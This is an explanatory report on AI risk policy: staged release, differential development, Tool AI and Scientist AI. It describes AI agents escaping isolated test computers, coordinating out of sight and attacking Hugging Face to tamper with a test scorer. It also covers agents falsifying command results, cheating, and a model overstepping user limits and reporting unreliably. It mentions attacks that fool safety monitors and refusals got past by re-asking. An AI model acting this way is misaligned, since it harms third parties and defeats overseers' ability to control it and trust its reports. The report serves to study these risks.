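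AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also measures the lag in hacking for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The lag for models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months, so by this measure the time available to defenders had shrunk.

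A newer estimate is a little longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't show that the window has widened again.

These figures all give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which is not necessarily how long the newest closed model will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attack tasks. Skill at exploiting flaws may therefore take longer to spread than earlier skills did. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette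 that an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 by around Christmas, about six months after Mythos 5 came out.

Attacks may also become much cheaper once the window closes. AISI estimates that one long run at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did worse, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by asking again.

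### A timeline for a software flaw

Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix on every affected machine. The times in this example are invented, except for the three months to fix the flaw, which matches the 90 days software maintainers usually get.

| Step | Time it takes | Months since the model appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaw | 1 month | 1 |
| Report and repair it | 3 months | 4 |
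| Most users install the repair | 2 months | 6 |
| The slowest users install it | 12 more months | 18 |

If the window lasts seven months, most users are protected a month before attackers get the tool, but the slowest are exposed for 11 months. If it lasts four months, attackers get the tool just as the repair comes out, leaving most users exposed for up to two months and the slowest for 14. Publishing the repair can also help attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw.

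Slow installation of security updates has caused serious harm before. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still lacked the patch and disrupted hospitals across England.

The table follows a single flaw, but AI tools find thousands at once. Clearing Project Glasswing's findings in open-source software would take another 25 years at the pace of its first five months, about 85 fixes a month. The actual time will surely be shorter, since many findings will prove minor or wrong and repairs should speed up. Maintainers can also start with the most dangerous flaws. Still, a window of four to seven months is clearly too short to clear the whole backlog, and an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

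Releasing in stages gives enough time to protect software like Firefox, which Mozilla can repair quickly and which mostly updates itself. The people most at risk use old equipment that is hard to update, or depend on code that a few volunteers maintain.

### A timeline for a biological threat

AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so Epoch AI's general lag of four months is only a rough guide for biology. Attackers would also need time to obtain materials and learn the laboratory work that most novices in the 2025 trial failed at. The timeline below allows a year for this. That figure is also invented, but the times for the defences come from real cases.

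| Months since the capability appeared | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A leading model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a government orders DNA screening |
| 4 | An open-weight model can do the same |
| 16 | An attacker who began in month 4 releases the pathogen |
| 18 | The screening rules take effect |
| 27 | Regulators authorise a vaccine |

The example's 18 months for introducing DNA-order screening comes from the American schedule. President Biden called for screening rules in October 2023, the government published them in April 2024, and they were due to apply from April 2025. Even on that schedule, the rules in the example arrive two months late. The actual rules covered only buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace them.

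The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was authorised in December 2020, about 11 months after the coronavirus genome was published. International health organisations want to cut this to 100 days. But an outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach about 1.6 million cases after 14 weeks. Real outbreaks slow down as people take precautions, but a vaccine developed after a biological attack would still come too late for many people.

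Scientists can't normally finish a vaccine during the window because they don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose, but they can prepare to respond faster. Toner suggests work on vaccines and antivirals that act against many viruses, along with stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and factories that can expand quickly. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers these as a sketch. Stockpiling equipment could probably be done within months, while new kinds of vaccine could easily take years.

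For biological threats, early warning has helped more than the lag before open-weight models catch up. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the window for that capability had already opened and that work on defences should start. By October 2026, governments had had about 20 months' notice. Having a better model than the attacker may not make up for lost time, because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, some fields, biotechnology among them, may favour attackers so heavily that even superior models can't provide a defence.

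### The economics of learning before scaling up

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be very harmful. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one, which may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that switched cannot switch back, and they do damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is some evidence that it isn't.

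Let μ be the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if so, and η the chance that an industry is then stuck. An industry should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × lasting loss from being stuck.

In their example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, it is best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption.

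If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower because faster growth also makes a disaster worse, and when the long-run benefits are huge, a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. This result depends on very large damages. When the damage in an industry is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

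Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it. The 40-year figure depends heavily on how long a disaster would take to arrive. If the average were two years instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, their equation gives full adoption after about 12 years. They also assume that society learns equally fast however many industries use the technology. In the 40-year example, no industry switches for roughly the first 18 years, yet people keep learning throughout. The model therefore supports waiting, but it doesn't show that limited use helps society learn.

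*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes two kinds of learning. People learn *by doing* when a firm scales up a technology and they see what happens, which risks spreading something dangerous. They learn *by waiting* when time passes and the scale stays the same, which delays the benefits. The right mixture is hard for a regulator to find because the firm may know more than the regulator about the technology and care less about the harm.

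Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a million users this quarter and ten million the next if nothing has gone wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives society the highest guaranteed minimum for its expected outcome, whatever the firm privately learns and however willing it is to take risks.

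Under an adaptive cap, the regulator limits the firm to the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A firm that goes right up to the cap gives society the result the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stays below it has probably learned something worrying, or wants to keep its options open in case bad news comes. Since the firm is keener on risk than society is, society also benefits when the firm holds back. Among policies that guarantee society at least the result the regulator would have chosen, the adaptive cap is provably the only one that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. A fixed tax on scaling up could discourage a firm even when expansion would be safe.

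The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the firm never profits from a technology that harms society. The last assumption could easily be false. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

The most important assumption is that nobody can undo scaling up. If a firm could reverse it at no cost, the best plan would often be to expand quickly and retreat at the first sign of trouble. Acemoglu and Lensman use a weaker assumption, letting some industries in their model switch back. Real deployments also vary in how easily they can be reversed. Anthropic switched off two hosted models within hours in June 2026, but Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear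 that they harmed learning.

Koh and Sanguanmoo say their result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, so it covers both reasons for releasing in stages. It doesn't determine how strict the cap should be. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal.

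### When stages fail

A small trial can't reveal a harm that appears only at scale. If something goes wrong once in ten million uses, a trial of a million uses will probably miss it, but 700 million people using a model once each would produce about 70 cases. Structural harm may not exist in a small trial, since a hundred firms that replace staff with AI may have no visible effect on wages.

Giving vetted security teams early access is a good way to learn whether a model helps defenders, but it reveals little about what criminals would do with the model. Developers can pay testers to imitate criminals, though the testers may not think of everything criminals would try. Releasing in stages also doesn't protect against harm a model causes inside the company before anyone else has access.

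Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. For example, a student who relies on a chatbot for years may lose skills, and a three-month trial would not reveal that risk. If each stage lasts three months and the harm takes three years to appear, a developer can pass 12 checks in a row without detecting it. Longer stages would help, but competitors may not wait that long to release their own systems.

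Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, and users may later find ways to make it more capable. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to prepare. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters therefore needs to stage access beforehand, by running the model on its own servers and leaving a safety margin for abilities that its tests missed.

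## Can the helpful kinds of AI be built first, or instead?

Staged release gives defenders time after a dangerous capability has appeared. *Differential development* starts earlier by speeding up protective or low-risk technologies relative to dangerous ones. If a vaccine that works against many viruses arrives before an AI model that can guide a novice through making a virus, how much time defenders get to adapt matters much less.

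Bostrom introduced the principle in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people would struggle to stop a useful technology completely but could affect the order in which technologies arrive. He applied this idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned it into advice for research funders and regulators, and named three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies, such as containment buildings for nuclear reactors, make a risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from harm from other sources. Substitutes, such as wind power in place of coal, provide a similar benefit with less risk.

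Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised a version called "d/acc" in a 2023 essay. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. Buterin prefers defences that don't need an authority to decide who deserves them. For example, better ventilation protects everyone in a building from airborne disease, whereas trusted access requires a company or government to choose the defenders.

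### How the sorting can go wrong

Ventilation is easy to classify as protective because it is almost useless to an attacker, but AI capabilities are harder to classify. As an invented example, suppose a tool for finding software flaws cuts successful attacks by 30% at organizations that install fixes promptly, but raises them by 50% at organizations that don't, because attackers use the tool too. If 80% of organizations install fixes promptly, attacks fall by 14% overall (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50). If only half do, attacks rise by 10%. Classifying the tool as protective therefore requires knowing who will use it and how fast they will act.

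A safety technique can speed up the development of the technology it is supposed to make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to a mass market, and so probably sped up the AI race that worried many of those researchers.

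Using AI to speed up mathematics could weaken encryption, which depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. By late 2026 there were rumours that AI had found shortcuts to solving them. AIAIAI.FYI, a news aggregator, relayed an Axios report that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI labs held major results in cryptography. AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption, but by early December the US government and companies including Google and OpenAI were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #197*. The rumours may turn out to be wrong, but a list of harmless subjects written a year earlier would almost certainly have included mathematics.

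David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. People can't tell what a technology will do while it is new and easy to steer, and by the time they can, it is hard to change. Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes identify the important technologies in time, and that a defence can still help after a harmful technology has spread. Their reply seems right for ventilation and protective equipment, but it is much less certain for AI capabilities, where attackers and defenders often want the same skill.

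### Restricting only the most dangerous training

Most proposals for an international AI project would put all frontier training under one organization, which would hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work in progress from the research group Forethought, suggests a narrower monopoly. The project would control only training runs that use more than a set amount of computing and are meant to produce AI that can either meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

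Forethought considers automated AI research the most worrying capability because it could make progress extremely fast. Governments would then have little time to respond to anything else, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. Companies could still train very large models for other purposes, with regular tests during training or with the project's supervisors on their staff.

The second half of the proposal is to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, negotiation and teaching. Governments could pay for this with grants, prizes or a promise to buy any system that meets a set standard. Forethought hopes such systems would help officials keep up when AI begins to change things quickly. Some of them, such as a system that finds treaties from which both sides gain, would be useful even in a rival's hands. This is less true of forecasting, which would also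 help a government plan an attack.

A reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could clearly define AI that does AI research. Forethought argues that the definition needn't be precise, because countries outlaw financial fraud without listing every form it can take. The comparison is imperfect because most honest business is clearly not fraud, whereas writing and debugging code is both a popular use of AI and a large part of AI research. A strict regulator might have to restrict every new model that was much better at programming, while a lenient one might miss the capability the rule was meant to cover. Forethought also concedes that outsiders might be able to fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

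### Specialised models and bounded services

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by building systems that do one thing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Given a protein's sequence, the model compares it with related sequences from other species and predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. It can't order chemicals, contact anyone or choose its next project. Two of the scientists behind it shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training it took 1/100,000 of the computation GPT-4 needed, according to Anthony Aguirre in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*.

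AlphaFold provides one very large benefit, but people still have to decide which proteins matter and test whether a drug works. Some jobs that seem narrow don't suit this approach. Aguirre points out that driving a car safely takes a lot of general knowledge about the world, which is part of why self-driving cars have been so difficult to develop.

A specialised model is very unlikely to escape human control, but people can still misuse it. The drug-design system that generated nerve agents was specialised. Leaving viral data out of a biology model's training helps, but fine-tuning can cheaply undo this. Replacing general agents with specialised biology models would therefore greatly reduce the risk of losing control but might do very little to reduce the risk of a biological attack.

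In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler extended the idea to nearly all useful work. He imagined a large collection of AI services in place of one general agent. Each service would have a defined task and limits on its time and resources. One might design a chip, another might test the design and a third might estimate its cost. Some services would develop new ones. People would get the benefits of very advanced AI without a single system that pursues long-term goals across all these fields.

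In principle this gives up very few benefits, but people have to divide up the work, check what passes between the parts and build many components. Aguirre accepts that modular systems may take more engineering than one enormous network, but argues that limits on computing would make them more attractive. Developers now often split a job among several AI agents, which is part of what Drexler described, but the agents are usually general models with a narrow assignment. OpenAI's agents also had an assigned task when they attacked Hugging Face. Drexler's approach can work only if the limits hold even when a component behaves badly.

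### A predictor without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a general, very intelligent system that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the danger to how developers train current models. Models learn to imitate people, who protect themselves and sometimes deceive others, and then learn to produce whatever earns a reward. The paper proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it.

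The first step is to rewrite the training data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes recording direct measurements and mathematical proofs as facts, and almost everything else as a statement by a particular source. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes "Someone said that red is the best color." The system then has no reason to adopt the opinions or aims in the text, and it can estimate whether a disputed claim is true.

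The second step is to train the *Predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of which words come next, so it can give a popular falsehood a high probability. For harder questions, another component generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability that each one is true.

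A predictor that could affect events might learn to make its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly on purpose. LawZero therefore requires that training never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, and developers couldn't choose between versions based on what happened after release.

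In the last step, the Predictor acts as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how likely serious harm is with and without that answer. If the difference is too large, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that its answer would cause harm, so the user doesn't get the answer.

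Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their main result is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

To find R, they group all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, the limit would be 10%, which is not much comfort. (These numbers are invented.)

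Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. They think C is small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. Both claims are plausible, but they are supported by arguments rather than measurements. Much of the safety argument also depends on the rewritten data, and the paper describes what that data must be like without giving a finished method for producing it.

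The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes from too little data, or agents that people build around the Predictor. The guardrail is supposed to help with misuse, but it faces the same problem as a classifier when a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question. Even if LawZero is right that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, a perfectly accurate system can still be much less useful than an agent, because somebody else has to do the work.

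As of late 2026, Scientist AI was still mostly a plan. Of the three papers on LawZero's research page in November, two describe the approach and the third reports experiments on existing language models. LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA donated computing power in July for training and testing the main components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

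That first product would make agents safer rather than replace them. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it would need as much investment as a frontier model. It would also have to withstand attempts to fool it. A UK AI Security Institute study, summarised by AIAIAI.FYI, found that carefully optimised attacks raised the rate at which a GPT-5.4 monitor missed bad behaviour from 0.2% to nearly 23%. LawZero expects its system to resist such tricks better because it would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record of what somebody wrote. Nobody can test this until the system is trained. Bengio also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI, as he told CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

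### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

Aguirre's proposal is more specific about what to forbid than about how to build AI. He argues that the worst danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. His proposal would allow developers to build systems with one of these properties or, with great care, two, but not all three. He calls the permitted systems *Tool AI*.

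Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that turned this idea into a scheme for regulators. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can do many-step tasks or take complex actions without much human oversight. A system is strongly general if it can do a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best.

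| Tier | Systems | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a study that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system is controllable, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
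| 4 | Over 10²⁷ calculations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Banned for now | Banned for now |

The institute put AlphaFold in tier 1 and OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, in tier 2. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, would probably belong in tier 3 because it has a range of expert skills and completed a 32-step network attack by itself. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable and hopes that AI will soon be able to write provably safe software to replace them. Until then, the tier 3 rule amounts to a ban on releasing tier 3 systems. In early 2025 this would mostly have meant giving up future products, but by late 2026 companies would have had to remove autonomy from products they already sold.

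The tiers are also a poor guide to the risk of misuse. A narrow model that was very good at designing viruses would be in tier 1 with AlphaFold, and its developer wouldn't have to register before training it. An audit might stop its release, but only after the model had been trained.

The institute claims that Tool AI can deliver almost all the benefits hoped for from more general and autonomous systems, including safer roads, better cancer diagnosis and new medicines. Aguirre is more cautious. He thinks forgoing those systems may sacrifice surprisingly little, because scientists with powerful tools can do a great deal, but he accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He expects that tools would still displace many workers and could help people make weapons, so he would strongly restrict which ones developers may publish. He thinks tools are probably manageable if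 they remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but the best systems have since become much more powerful.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect autonomous AI systems to outcompete those that need human approval. The first is economic. If a job has 100 steps and an AI system takes a minute over each, an agent finishes in 1 hour 40 minutes. If a person must spend five minutes approving each step, the job takes 10 hours, and most customers will prefer the agent.

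Customers can keep most of the speed if people check only the five steps that would be hardest to undo, since the job then takes just over two hours. But someone has to know in advance which steps those are. Posting a file online is routine for many agents, yet it was the worrying step when an early version of Mythos Preview published details of its exploit without being asked.

Gwern's second reason is that agents should also be better at thinking. A system that can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that is only given data. Bengio and his co-authors answered part of this in 2025 by arguing that a system can design experiments using only probabilities. If two theories predict different results from one experiment and the same result from another, the first experiment is more informative, and a predictor can work this out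 without a goal of its own. A person or a separate program still has to run the experiment, so the predictor will probably learn more slowly than an agent that controls its own laboratory.

A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it will take technical guardrails, security and law. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One option he mentions is to train systems that are bad at planning ahead, which would presumably also make them less useful.

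The advantage of building agents this way is that the goal and the list of permitted actions are in ordinary code that people can read, whereas some of a current agent's aims may be hidden in its network. The developer can also make the program check every action with the guardrail. But this only helps if the person running the program wants the guardrail. Someone with a copy of the Predictor could leave the guardrail out, so a developer would have to control access even to a system without goals by keeping it on its own servers, just as it would with a dangerous agent.

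### What is speeding up science?

If specialised models produced nearly all of AI's scientific benefits, society could restrict general agents and lose little. AlphaFold is good evidence for this view, but several results from 2026 are evidence against it. Anthropic reports that its general models beat specialised protein models in one test on viruses, and that Mythos 5.1's protein designs worked far more often than is typical. Specialised models may still have contributed to results like these, because a general agent can run other design programs.

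General models have also done well in mathematics. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the mathematician Gil Kalai reported that OpenAI released papers on 24 November that disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about how many steps it can take to travel between the corners of a many-sided shape. The papers also settle the sunflower conjecture, a well-known question about overlapping sets. OpenAI mainly builds general models, but a company can train a general model very heavily in one subject, so these results don't prove that broad training was essential. The mathematician Terence Tao has criticised big technology companies' AI proofs for lacking understanding, and expects more from teams of people and AI.

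These results are better evidence that science benefits from general models than that it benefits from autonomous ones. A model can write a proof without acting in the outside world, and mathematicians can check it. The speed-up that Anthropic reported in drug design came from its experts working with Mythos 5. In biology, where experiments often take longer than the thinking, waiting for a person's approval may add little delay. Requiring approval would sacrifice more of the benefit in software, where much of an agent's value comes from working for hours without supervision.

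The definition of autonomy therefore affects which models a rule restricts. Under the Future of Life Institute's wording, a model that works alone for a day on a proof could count as strongly autonomous even without an internet connection. A rule that instead limited access to outside systems would let mathematicians keep that model while still restricting agents that can break into a company's network. But it wouldn't stop a user from asking the same model to attack an encryption scheme.

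## Which harms do safeguards against misuse leave untouched?

A rule meant to keep an autonomous model away from outside systems protects people only if the model can't get past it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated computers and attacked Hugging Face. No customer had access to the model behind most of the attack, so checks on customers could not have prevented it.

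### An attack that no user asked for

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's alerts led the company to the agents.

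Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it.

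Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject such answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how answers were obtained, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

The agents' motive was to pass a test, and many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and left. Another noted that Hugging Face was outside its assignment but carried on when a fellow agent told it to.

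The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from one week. Their agreement with the company excluded any assessment of how well its safeguards had worked, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

### Why checks on users and releases come too late

Classifiers screen for dangerous requests, but this request was legitimate and came from OpenAI's own staff, who would have passed any vetting. Staged release begins after this kind of testing. Developers also have a good reason to test with safeguards off, since they need to know what the model can do without them. A new model may therefore have the fewest safeguards while its developer is still learning what it can do.

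Some of the protections on OpenAI's public products would have helped if the company had used them in the test. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the model broke into infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, which gave them an advantage in detecting it.

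A hundredfold drop for each agent is also less than a hundredfold drop in the chance of an attack, because one agent that finds a way in can show the rest. In July, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1% chance of starting a break-in. At least one almost certainly will. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one starts a break-in is still

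1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰

or about 11%.

Better procedures would have helped too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this activity was.

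Other incidents were similar. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests before restoring access to a limited group. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and more than 50 cases of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

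On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This should limit the damage once someone notices a problem, but in July nobody gave such an order for days.

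### A shelved model, and reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It would continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done.

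In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI hoped to keep the underlying base model and train new versions from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is decent evidence that a check before release can catch a badly behaved model. Such a check protects the public, but the developer's own systems, and anything they connect to, are exposed during testing.

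Developers catch much of this behaviour by monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI uses *monitorability* to mean how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning is much harder to monitor than one that writes down that it is about to cheat.

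The July agents were fairly easy to monitor because their reasoning often described exactly what they were doing. Greenblatt reports that agents falsified the record of a command's result in over 7% of the transcripts, but only in easily noticed trials, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A monitor that would have caught these agents may miss later models. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable.

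On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, and the autumn's smaller incidents were also warnings of a kind. But people can learn from an incident only if they discover it, and they discovered this one partly because the agents were so easy to read.

### When safety makes a model more useful

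AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend would separate the benefits of AI from the risk of losing control of it. People want such systems anyway. An agent that stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work is safer and also more useful, because its user can give it more work and spend less time checking the results.

For example, Long Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many.

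A sceptic could say that in the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI mostly gave up a product that would have annoyed its customers. Thezvi reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. If so, commercial pressure favoured safety.

User demand won't always make models safer. Users notice when an agent deletes the wrong file, but they can't tell when a model misbehaves only while nobody is watching. Users also want persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to stop before finishing a task, which is an improvement for most customers, but such persistence is also part of what led the July agents into Hugging Face. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that there is a trade-off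 for anything in safety and alignment.

### The safety tax

The *safety tax* is the extra money or time a developer needs to make a system safe, or the capability the system loses as a result. If an unsafe model costs $100 million to develop and an equally capable safe one costs $125 million, the tax is 25%. As an example of lost capability, InstructGPT's training made it slightly worse on some standard language tests, although its developers found a way to recover most of the loss.

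OpenAI has sacrificed a good deal for safety since July. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has written of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security. It also maintains that safety doesn't stand in the way of progress and is what allows it to go further. Both statements can be true, because safety measures can slow research now and make more progress possible later. But a company in a race gets that later benefit only if it is still ahead by then.

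In the 2024 essay *Safety Tax Functions*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating the safety tax at each level of capability instead of treating it as a single number. The tax is low for weak systems, because they can't do much damage and people can check their work. It rises as systems become able to do serious harm and evade people's checks. It may fall again at very high levels, because by then AI could have done much of the safety research and people might have dependable methods. The tax would peak in between, perhaps for systems moderately beyond human ability.

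These invented numbers show why a peak matters. Suppose developers will pay a tax of up to 30%.

| Capability of the system (invented) | Safety tax |
|---|---|
| Helps experts | 5% |
| Matches experts | 20% |
| Moderately better than experts | 70% |
| Far better than experts | 15% |

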